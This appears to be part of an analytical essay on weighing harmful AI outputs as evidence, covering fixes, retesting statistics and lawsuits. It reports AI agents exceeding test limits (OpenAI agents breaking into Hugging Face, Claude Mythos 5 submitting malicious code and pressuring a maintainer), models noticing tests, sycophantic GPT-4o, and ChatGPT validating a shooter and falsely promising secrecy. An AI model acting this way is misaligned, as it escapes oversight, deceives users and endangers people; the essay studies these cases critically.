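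xAI's tests, as the company describes them, would put the outdated instructions near the top of this scale as a cause of Grok's antisemitic posts. Outsiders saw only that the posts stopped when xAI switched Grok off and that the company then changed Grok's instructions, which supports a rating of "possible".

The same scale is harder to apply to a person's injury. If Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, as OpenAI says, a drug assessor would have another explanation to consider and might rate ChatGPT's role no higher than "possible". But the criteria are for chemicals and don't cover the content of messages, which is his family's most important evidence.

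Even in medicine, the grades cannot give an accurate probability or prove a connection, and most reports end up as "possible" or "probable", according to the WHO-UMC guidance. UMC's *Clinical assessment* states that identifying a safety signal, meaning a suspected effect that deserves wider attention, typically takes more than one report.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

An AI company can rerun a conversation 10,000 times without hurting anyone, whereas doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a suspect drug again to see what happens. If the threat appeared in 20 of those runs, its estimated rate in that conversation would be 0.2%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.12% to 0.31%. That rate would not apply to other conversations, but the company could rerun those too, changing one part of the system each time. AI companies therefore have much less excuse than drug companies for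 leaving a striking case unexplained.

Reports about a drug from different years can be added together because the drug is the same chemical each year. Ten reports about a chatbot may concern ten different combinations of model, instructions and filters, and adding them together can make a series of separate, short-lived faults look like one lasting problem. Anyone who wants to rerun a reported case has to act quickly or keep the old version, because nobody can rerun it once that exact version no longer exists.

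Unlike drug side effects, harmful outputs can also spread from person to person, because people can reuse a public prompt. Thousands of people can get the same picture from one prompt, so fifty reports may come from a single weakness that one person found. The likelihood ratios for several reports are calculated as if each failure were independent, so they would greatly exaggerate the strength of that evidence.

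### Early warnings or separate product faults?

Many people who cite a chatbot's threat worry less about that chatbot than about far more capable future systems. They see present cases as early warnings of a weakness that all such systems share. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) argues that Grok's sexualised pictures and its "MechaHitler" posts hint at a deeper problem that will become much more serious as AI gets smarter. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the behaviour they found, such as lying to users and ignoring direct instructions, a precursor to more serious scheming. They say it could become catastrophic, but do not claim that it will.

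The pseudonymous writer Gwern, discussing Bing's threats, argues that a real warning will by definition look amateurish, and perhaps even adorable. Gwern compares this to a small child threatening to kill someone. People laugh because children almost always grow into decent adults, but there is no such guarantee for AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent system would give no warning at all, so any clear disaster that people survive will probably come from a much weaker system. It recommends reacting to the warnings already visible.

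The opposing view is that these outputs are faults in particular products, with ordinary causes. An opinion article in China Daily (2026) complains that "AI doomers leap" from incidents such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide to the conclusion that smarter AI will threaten humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) provide a more general basis for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity was, and object to treating it as a separate species. On that view, a dangerous reply is a reason to improve products and hold companies responsible, but it is weak evidence about machines that do not exist yet.

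Shocking replies will occur whether AI systems share a deep weakness or companies simply make mistakes in products with a billion users. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and a shocking reply by itself can hardly settle which explanation is right. Gwern's argument is a good reason not to dismiss a failure because it looks silly, but it does not make a silly failure evidence of danger, since people who blame ordinary mistakes expect silly failures too.

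The two sides also disagreed over a much more serious event. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The event involved actions rather than violent text, but the argument was the same. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that OpenAI had neglected "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She thinks that talk of machines with intentions suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its models look powerful. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, also noted that OpenAI's disclosure described neither negligence nor a badly configured test environment.

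The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the episode a "normal accident" in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The sociologist Charles Perrow used that term for accidents that complex, tightly connected systems are bound to have eventually. The term therefore implies that more such accidents will happen, even though "normal" may sound reassuring.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), compares the break-in with incidents in tests of Anthropic's models and asks whether the two companies have crossed a shared threshold of capability. A pattern across companies would support the early-warning side, but OpenAI and Anthropic also disclose more than most of their rivals, which could explain why the known incidents cluster there. IST also found that in all the incidents, some safeguards were off,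 nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a route to the internet. Khlaaf could cite those shared conditions to support her own argument.

Anthropic's disclosure included the total number of test runs reviewed, so a rate can be calculated. IST reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. Unless every run could reach the internet, the rate among those that could must have been higher.

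The product-fault view would gain support if failures disappeared when companies fixed specific mistakes, and if careful companies had far fewer failures. There is some evidence for this view. xAI traced Grok's posts to particular instructions, and the ten chatbots tested on the same violent scenarios responded very differently from one another. The early-warning view would gain support if a failure kept returning in new forms at different companies, or became more frequent or more serious as models improved while their safeguards stayed the same.

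One detail of the OpenAI case comes close to that last test. According to IST, OpenAI said the weakness in its test environment was not new and earlier models had stopped at the same obstacle. The newer models got through. Khlaaf is still right that better engineering could have prevented the break-in, but the same gap had been harmless while the models were weaker. Such faults are therefore relevant to future systems, even if each has an ordinary cause, because a more capable model can turn an old, apparently minor mistake into a serious one.

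## Does a case still count after the company has fixed it?

Many famous harmful outputs stop appearing soon after the first news story, because the company changes something. From then on, its defenders call the case out of date while its critics go on citing it. They are often arguing about different things, because one case can support three claims:

- The product does this now.
- The developer's testing missed the fault, or the developer knew about it and released the product anyway.
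- Systems of this kind can fail in this way.

A working fix makes the claim about the present product false. It does not change the claim about testing, since the fault still reached the public. Its effect on the claim about similar systems depends on whether it removed the cause. Suppose a chatbot posts slurs because a command makes it repeat whatever users type. If the company deletes the command, the case is little evidence about chatbots that never had one. If the company only blocks a list of slurs, users can still make the chatbot repeat anything not on the list, and any other chatbot with such a command has the same weakness.

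### How deep does the fix go?

The table orders common fixes roughly by how much of the product they change.

| Fix | What the company changes | What can remain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked words | A list of terms that the product refuses | Every other wording of the same request | Copilot Designer, 2024 |
| Output filter | A program that checks the finished text or picture | The model still produces the harmful output, and the filter misses some of it | The filters on ChatGPT's pictures |
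| Changed instructions | The system prompt | The model's tendency to react badly to similar text from another source | Grok after its antisemitic posts |
| Rollback | The whole model, which goes back to an earlier version | Any fault that the earlier version already had | GPT-4o, 2025 |
| Retraining | The model itself | Bad behaviour in situations that the new training did not cover | OpenAI's repair of a misaligned GPT-4o in its laboratory |
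| Withdrawal | The product or feature goes offline | The same fault in related products, or in this one if it comes back | Tay, 2016 |

A shallow fix is often the right first step, because retraining takes longer and can introduce new faults. Withdrawing the product protects users most completely, but a company can do it without learning what went wrong.

Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of fix a company has made. After Gemini told a student to die, Google said only that it had taken action to prevent similar replies. Editors of the AI Incident Database have tried since 2023 to record companies' official responses to incidents, and Richards and colleagues examined the records as of March 2025. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had a report tagged "response", and 97% of the tagged reports were not official responses. Many described the reactions of victims or legislators, or quoted a spokesperson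 contacted by a journalist. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. In these, the companies said they intended to improve but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently. The count excludes company blog posts that nobody submitted to the database, so five is too low a figure for all companies, but the lack of detail matches most of the cases described so far.

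### Copilot Designer, March 2024

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, spent three months trying to get action over Copilot Designer, the new name for the Bing picture generator that had given Josh McDuffie his gory pictures in late 2023. The two cases differ in how much the user contributed, because Jones complained mainly about the tool's responses to harmless requests. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, quotes his example that when he typed only "car accident", the tool tended to add a sexually objectified woman to some of the pictures. Jones also reported violent images and pictures of underage drinking and drug use.

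Microsoft first advised Jones to take his findings to OpenAI, which made the underlying model, DALL-E 3. He asked OpenAI to suspend DALL-E and got no reply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*. In December 2023 he posted his letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn. A manager then told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete the post, and he did. Microsoft also told him to email its Office of Responsible AI. By his account, the office apparently neither tracked complaints nor passed them to the developers. In February he met US Senate staff. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, and urged Microsoft to take the tool off the market until it was safer.

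Reporters could check Jones's claims on the live product. The broadcaster CNBC replicated his results, according to GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot*, which lists demons and monsters alongside terms from the abortion debate, teenagers with assault rifles, and sexualised women in violent scenes. The editor who wrote the Tom's Hardware article ran his own tests that week and got a series of antisemitic stereotypes from a two-word prompt that mentioned a Jewish manager. Because two newsrooms had got offensive pictures themselves, it was hard to argue that Jones had made his up. None of the reports gives a rate, though, so "some of the pictures" could mean one in three or one in fifty.

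By 8 March, two days after the letters, Microsoft had blocked "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. The tool also refused to draw children or teenagers playing assassins with rifles, and it warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). It still produced violent car-crash scenes and pictures that raised copyright problems.

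Microsoft had blocked some political phrases, but the subject of Jones's leading example still produced violent images. Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* quotes the company as saying that the new controls would "mitigate misuse of the system". But the complaint was about people who had typed two innocent words, which is hardly misuse. Blocking "pro choice" also stops people from making ordinary campaign posters, and it doesn't fix whatever made the model produce a demon from an abortion slogan.

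The case is still good evidence about how Microsoft handled the problem before the letters, but what it shows depends on Jones's role, which reporters describe differently. GZERO Media describes him as a red-teamer (someone who attacks a product to find its faults) whose job was to test the tool. Tom's Hardware says he did not work on Microsoft's AI team. His job title, and the company's thanks for his "effort in studying and testing" its technology, fit the second description better. If testing was his job, Microsoft's process found the fault and managers failed to act, whereas if he was a volunteer, the official testers may have missed it. Either way, Microsoft had known of his concerns for about three months.

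The case is mixed evidence about other products. Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" lay in DALL-E, but that ChatGPT users would not get the same pictures because OpenAI had added different safeguards. So the weakness probably existed outside Microsoft's product, and better safeguards could keep much of the harmful output from reaching users. Neither point depends on whether Microsoft's blocking of certain words worked.

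### The glue answer comes back

Google's fix for its advice to put glue on pizza failed when someone asked a different question. After screenshots of the advice appeared in May 2024, Google stopped showing AI Overviews for the searches that had produced it. Then a developer, Colin McMillen, searched for how much glue to add to pizza. 9to5Google reported that an AI Overview again recommended glue, this time citing news articles about the original mistake. The Verge got the same result. By the time 9to5Google tried the search, Google had apparently switched off the overview for it and similar ones.

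McMillen worded the question as if glue belongs on pizza, and hardly anyone who had not heard the story would ask it. The answer is therefore poor evidence about the risk to ordinary cooks, but much better evidence about the cause of the error. The system first presented a joke as advice, then presented reports of that mistake as advice. Both times, it repeated what the source said but failed to identify its purpose. Google's fix removed the answer from certain searches without correcting that weakness. News coverage can also help a chatbot correct itself, as it did when Grok used Full Fact's articles, so nobody could have known in advance which effect the publicity would have.

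The AI Incident Database has a category for recurrences called variants, which Atherton and McGregor define as separate incidents that involve the same system and have substantially similar causes and harms. The second glue answer comes close, but it would probably not qualify, because nobody seems to have relied on it. Under their guide, editors can attach a company's fix to the existing record as a response. The fix does not close or remove the record, so readers can't infer from a case's presence in the database that the fault still exists.

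### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most informative account of a fix concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Some of them would have been in a state where such encouragement is dangerous.

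OpenAI fixed its sycophantic model in two steps. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. This was fast, but it left the same model in use. On Monday they began replacing it with the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Why had nobody stopped the update? OpenAI describes several checks, and each failed in its own way:

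- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- The safety tests that could block a release looked mostly for harm by malicious users.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it.

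The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In the trial with users, OpenAI then judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, so the trial was almost useless as a check on flattery, and adding participants would not have fixed this.

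OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. If it has, the episode is now weaker evidence about OpenAI's testing than it was in May 2025. It remains direct evidence that a large developer's checks could all look acceptable, or nearly so, while the product had a fault that became obvious within two days of public use.

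The rollback removed whatever the update had added, but it could not show which of several combined changes had caused the sycophancy, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Restoring the older model did not eliminate sycophancy either. OpenAI wrote that its staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while", so they evidently had concerns before this update. The rollback does little to weaken the case as evidence that chatbots trained on human approval can learn to flatter.

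### How to check a fix

A tester should begin with the original prompt, preferably with the original settings and earlier messages. This is the easiest check to pass, because the company knows exactly which words people will try. A small change of wording got McDuffie past Microsoft's fix, so the tester should then reword the request as other users might and try related subjects. Finally, the tester should repeat all these checks on later versions, since a new model or system prompt can bring back an old fault by accident.

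How many clean results are enough? If a harmful reply has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean attempts, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. To rule out rates above one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 clean attempts.

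A reader also needs to know how often the output appeared before the fix, and very few public cases include that rate. If the original prompt produced gore 20% of the time, 14 clean attempts are decent evidence of a change, since an unchanged product would produce no gore in 14 attempts only about 4% of the time. If the original rate was one in 1,000, an unchanged product would pass a test of 300 attempts 74% of the time.

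The bound applies only to what the tester sampled. Three hundred runs of one prompt put an upper bound on the failure rate for that prompt, but another wording might still produce the harmful output every time. If the tester tries 30 randomly chosen rewordings and none works, the rule gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of such rewordings that would. If 5% of them would work, a user who tried 20 at random would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one that did.

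Old cases can also be used to test safeguards in general. For *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues collected problematic exchanges with AI systems from publicly reported incidents, then ran current moderation filters on them to see whether the filters would have prevented the incidents. They found a significant gap in protection. Misinformation was the most common kind of hazard in their collection, which may explain part of the gap, because a filter that looks for threats or slurs has little to detect in a calm, polite, false answer such as the glue advice. Published failures are a skewed sample, so the results can't show what share of all harmful outputs filters would catch. But a company that says a filter would stop a repeat of an old case should at least run the filter on that case.

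### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an unusually thorough comparison of a failure with the behaviour of later models. The failure involved an AI agent's actions rather than violent text, but the problem of interpretation is the same. In July 2026 the institute was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. It took actions outside the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the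 attack caused no real-world harm.

The institute's researchers then rebuilt the situation without any connection to the internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started each run from a summary of the model's earlier work and changed what the summary contained, in effect testing whether changed instructions would fix the behaviour. With 16 added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three runs out of 25. The explicit order removed most of the behaviour, but 12% is still an alarming rate after such a clear instruction. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

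They also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the obstacle mentioned most often in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
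| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |

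The fall from 60% to almost nothing among Anthropic's models suggests a successful fix, though the evidence for any single model is weaker. Opus 5.5 had no attacks in 300 runs, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on its attack rate at about 1%. The true bound should be somewhat higher, because the runs were three repetitions of 100 scenarios and so were not fully independent. Mythos 5.1 had one attack in 300 runs, which gives an equivalent bound of about 1.6%. The test can't show which of the two is safer, but it clearly shows that both behaved very differently from Mythos 5 in these scenarios.

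It is harder to explain why the later models behaved better. A model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models mentioned it much more often, and were also better at identifying the test's purpose when the researchers asked them afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. The results were less favorable when Anthropic replayed a different incident involving Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still "at concerning rates".

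Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wrote that it might be in a test in 270 of 300 runs and attacked in none. Only the other 30 runs would resemble real use, and by the rule of three, 30 runs without an attack rule out only attack rates above about 10%. In some of those 30, the model might also have recognised the test without writing so. A better experiment would use scenarios that are harder to recognise as tests, to check whether the attacks came back.

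Other entries in the table show why neither a zero nor a newer version is a reason for reassurance. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if they had been smaller. OpenAI's later models attacked more often, but that rise is hard to interpret. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently when they are real. Suspicion can distort a test in either direction, because a model may behave better than it otherwise would if it suspects its conduct is being tested, or worse if it treats its surroundings as fake.

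Giving a later model the original prompt from a famous chatbot failure is a weak test of whether the problem has been fixed. The model's training data may include accounts of the case, and the prompt is very easy to recognise as a test. A good answer therefore shows only that the model handles that prompt, which there was already little reason to doubt.

### Out of date, or likely to return?

People who object to old cases are right that citing them can misrepresent current products. Microsoft has long since replaced the model and instructions behind Bing Chat's threats of February 2023. Someone who quotes those threats in the present tense is making a false statement about the current product, and may steer a parent or a government buyer away from a safe option or toward a worse one. Objectors can also argue that if critics treat fixed and unfixed faults alike, a company gains no reputation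 by fixing a fault and loses some by publishing a frank account of it, as OpenAI did.

If assessors dropped every case that a company had fixed, they would have few cases left, because companies tend to patch whatever gets publicity. A company could ship a careless product, wait for the press to find the worst faults, block those prompts, and claim a clean record. Each case would look isolated and finished, and nobody would notice that the same weakness kept returning under new wording. Courts have their own reasons for limiting the use of later repairs as proof of fault, but those rules do not bind someone estimating a risk.

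The disagreement depends largely on how often fixes last, which nobody seems to have measured. In all four retests described so far, the fix failed. Reworded prompts still produced gore in Image Creator, Copilot Designer still produced violent crashes after it was changed, the glue answer returned, and Mindgard got more disturbing pictures after OpenAI had added safeguards. But this sample is badly biased, because a fix that still works is not news. For each of these failures there could be dozens of successful repairs that nobody has had reason to mention. To measure the rate, somebody would have to take a list of reported cases, chosen without regard to what happened later, and retest all of them after a fixed interval.

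Until then, it is reasonable to judge each fix by how far it addresses the cause of the failure. Blocking particular words gives little reason to expect that the failure mode has gone. There is much more reason to expect this when a fix follows from a tested explanation of the cause and still works with new wordings and in later versions. For fixes between these two, such as the GPT-4o rollback, it is fair to conclude that the reported behaviour has stopped but that the underlying tendency may remain.

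### Citing a fixed case fairly

A fair citation gives the version, the date and the current status. The product's name doesn't identify the version. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name, and somebody who used "GPT-4o" on 20, 26 and 30 April 2025 got a different model on 26 April. Companies often don't publish version numbers, which makes the date even more important. It should be the date the output appeared, since an article or a lawsuit may follow months later.

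A case's status should include who checked it and when. "Microsoft says it has fixed this" is different from "a reporter tried 50 rewordings of the prompt in June and none reproduced the harmful output". If nobody has published a retest, that is an acceptable status.

A fair citation of Jones's case in 2026 would say that in March 2024, Copilot Designer added sexualised or violent content to pictures from some plain prompts. It would add that Microsoft blocked several terms that week, but violent car-crash scenes still appeared afterwards. The present-tense claim "Microsoft's image generator makes violent pictures from innocent prompts" would be misleading. A writer who wants to use the case as evidence about today's image generators would have to test one.

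## How do courts, regulators and companies use these cases?

Anyone who cites a harmful output should describe it fairly. Those who use one to seek damages, prosecute a company or inform investors must also meet their own institutions' standards, which differ widely.

| Who uses the case | What they have to establish | How far one authentic output gets them |
|---|---|---|
| A family suing for damages | Fault or a defect that helped to cause the injury, as more likely than not | It proves what the product wrote, but not fault or cause |
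| A state attorney general suing under consumer law | That the company misled the public | Quite far, if the company had promised that such outputs would not occur |
| A criminal prosecutor | Every element of a crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Far enough to open an investigation |
| A company that must report incidents | Whether the event meets a definition in the law | Usually nowhere, because the definitions require serious harm |
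| A company writing to its investors | Whether a reasonable investor would consider the risk important | Usually nowhere, unless it could cost the company a lot of money |

The Miami Herald reports that Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into ChatGPT in April 2026, after prosecutors read the chats of the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A conviction would usually require proof of what people at OpenAI knew or intended, which a chat log does not record.

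### What a plaintiff has to prove

In an American lawsuit over a chatbot, the plaintiff usually claims negligence, a defective product, or both. Negligence means that the company owed people a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the injury as a result. A defect claim is about the product itself, and in California a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Any large chatbot will occasionally produce a harmful reply, so lawyers tend to argue about whether a safer design was available. A test of ten chatbots on the same violent scenarios is more useful for that argument than many screenshots from one of them, because it shows what rival companies managed to prevent.

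The plaintiff must then show that the defect or negligence caused the injury. In suits over drugs and chemicals, some American courts ask whether exposure at least doubled the risk. Exposure accounts for more than half of the injuries among exposed people only if it more than doubles the risk, by the same formula that gave a prompt's share of harmful outputs. Nobody seems to have a figure for how much chatbot use changes the risk of suicide or violence, so lawyers argue from the messages and the person's earlier history, as OpenAI does in Raine.

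Foreseeability is often the hardest part of a case when the user hurt somebody else. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Earlier public cases can help a plaintiff show that the company was on notice of a danger. A news article about a chatbot's violent reply is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove what the chatbot wrote. The same article may be admissible to show that the company had heard about the problem, because then it doesn't matter whether the article was right. An earlier case offered to prove a defect must also be substantially similar to the one that injured the plaintiff, but courts tend to accept a looser similarity when it is offered to show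 notice.

A warning can show that a company knew of a danger only if it came before the injury. The Raines' lawsuit of August 2025 could not have alerted OpenAI to the danger Adam was in, but the company received it about eight months before Mathias Habib died, so the Habib family's lawyers can cite it. Direct complaints are stronger evidence. Shane Jones spent three months telling Microsoft about Copilot Designer's violent pictures, so the company could hardly deny knowing about them.

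The number of lawsuits against a company is a poor measure of how many warnings it has had, because one event can lead to many suits. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over deaths and other harm to consumers by early September 2026. Thirty were new suits over a single event, the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

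### Can a plaintiff use a later fix as proof?

Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself, and a month later the company adds a filter that would have stopped the reply. Jurors might well take the filter as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later fix like this to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. One reason is that companies might delay repairs if each one could be used against them. Another is that careful companies also improve their products, so an improvement is weak evidence that the old version was unreasonable.

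The rule still allows a plaintiff to use the later measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. The plaintiff may also use it to prove that the company controlled the product or that the precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that point. For example, if an engineer testifies that nobody could have built such a filter, the plaintiff may respond with evidence that the company built one in a month.

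California's equivalent, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, is narrower. It bars later safety measures as proof of negligence or culpable conduct and does not mention defects. *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) concerned a vehicle whose maker had switched to a stronger metal for the gearbox housing after an accident. The California Supreme Court held that the section does not apply to strict product liability, in which the plaintiff need not prove fault. The court doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one repair out of evidence.

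The difference matters for OpenAI because it faces suits in both systems. Raine is in a California state court, where safeguards that OpenAI added after Adam's death could be used as evidence for a strict liability claim but not for a negligence claim. The Tumbler Ridge suits are in federal court, where judges generally apply Rule 407 even to state-law claims. OpenAI says it made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible after the shooting. The families could not use that change to prove negligence, but they could use it if OpenAI argued that looser criteria were unworkable.

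Both rules apply only to measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit. If a company adds a filter after one user's death and another user dies a year later, the second family can use the filter as evidence of what the company knew and could do. Many federal courts also distinguish a repair from an investigation, so a frank account of what went wrong, like the one OpenAI published about its sycophantic GPT-4o, may be admissible even when the repair is not.

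### The Character.AI settlements

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google told several courts that they had agreed to settle lawsuits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Megan Garcia filed the best-known suit after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Google was a defendant because it had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. The court filings did not give the terms of the agreement.

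No court had decided whether the chatbot was defective or helped to cause Sewell's death. A federal judge had let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025, but at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. People sometimes cite such a ruling as though the judge had found the allegations true.

A settlement is weak evidence of who would have won. Suppose a company thinks it has a 20% chance of losing $50 million at trial, and that the trial would cost it $5 million. Its expected loss is $15 million (0.2 × 50 + 5), so it saves money by settling for anything less, even though it expects to win. Avoiding bad publicity is another reason to settle. The settlement doesn't affect the authenticity of the chats that Garcia's lawyers quoted, and the claim about cause remains unproven.

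### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and brother in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI's automated safeguards had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, and she later opened a second one.

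The public evidence about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats has improved a great deal since the first reports. In September, when British Columbia sued OpenAI for not alerting the police, the province's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). That autumn the magazine Mother Jones described some of the conversations, partly from unnamed sources. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed but allowed narrow redactions, mainly for advice about weapons and explosives (CP24, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

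*‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the chats from the families' complaint. In spring 2025 Van Rootselaar wrote that she thought about a mass-casualty attack. ChatGPT replied that violent thoughts without any intention of acting were more common than people realised. That was a defensible answer to a first message. She then wrote that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them, and the next morning ChatGPT called fantasies about terrorism and mass destruction a "valid fantasy lane". In another exchange, she discussed a shooting at a mall in Edmonton and asked what would stop her. ChatGPT answered, "I’m not calling the cops. I’m not turning you in." When she pointed out that it was a bot and could not call anyone, it added that she could tell it anything "and no one would know".

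That last assurance was false for at least the first account, which OpenAI's systems flagged and people reviewed. It was only generated text, like ChatGPT's invented report to Allan Brooks about a human review. So was a passage that looks very damaging to OpenAI, in which ChatGPT told her that she had "bridged fantasy and reality" and that this was dangerous. A jury may take that passage as a sign that the system could recognise the danger, but it does not prove that anyone at OpenAI had read it.

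The families also allege that ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its safeguards and sent its final message on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports both allegations and most of OpenAI's answers below.

| Question | The plaintiffs | OpenAI | What could help to settle it |
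|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI not call the police in June 2025? | Its investigators recommended it, and the company twice refused, partly to protect its reputation and valuation | Reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning"; neither Sam Altman, the chief executive, nor the company's valuation had any part in the decision | Internal messages from that month |
| Did it have to? | Yes, and a single call could have prevented the attack | No, because it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn | A ruling on the law |
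| How did ChatGPT treat her? | It validated her plans and helped with them | It refused more than 1,800 prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times | The complete chats, in order |

British Columbia's claim that OpenAI's leaders overruled the safety team in the June decision relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The newspaper and the lawsuit are therefore not independent sources for the claim. Altman wrote to the town last spring that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, but his apology does not show who made the decision or why.

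The comparison with psychotherapists comes from California law. Under *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), therapists there must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having any such duty and says that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any plaintiff. The lack of any such reference would be a good answer if the Tarasoff rule applied unchanged, but a court could expect more or less of a company that reviews flagged chats from a great many users than of a therapist with one patient.

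OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively, as it did in Raine, and the product's 1,800 refusals are relevant to how it usually behaved. But a jury may think that so many refusals to one person gave the company ample reason to look at her second account. It would matter how many of the refusals concerned violence and whether they came before or after the ban.

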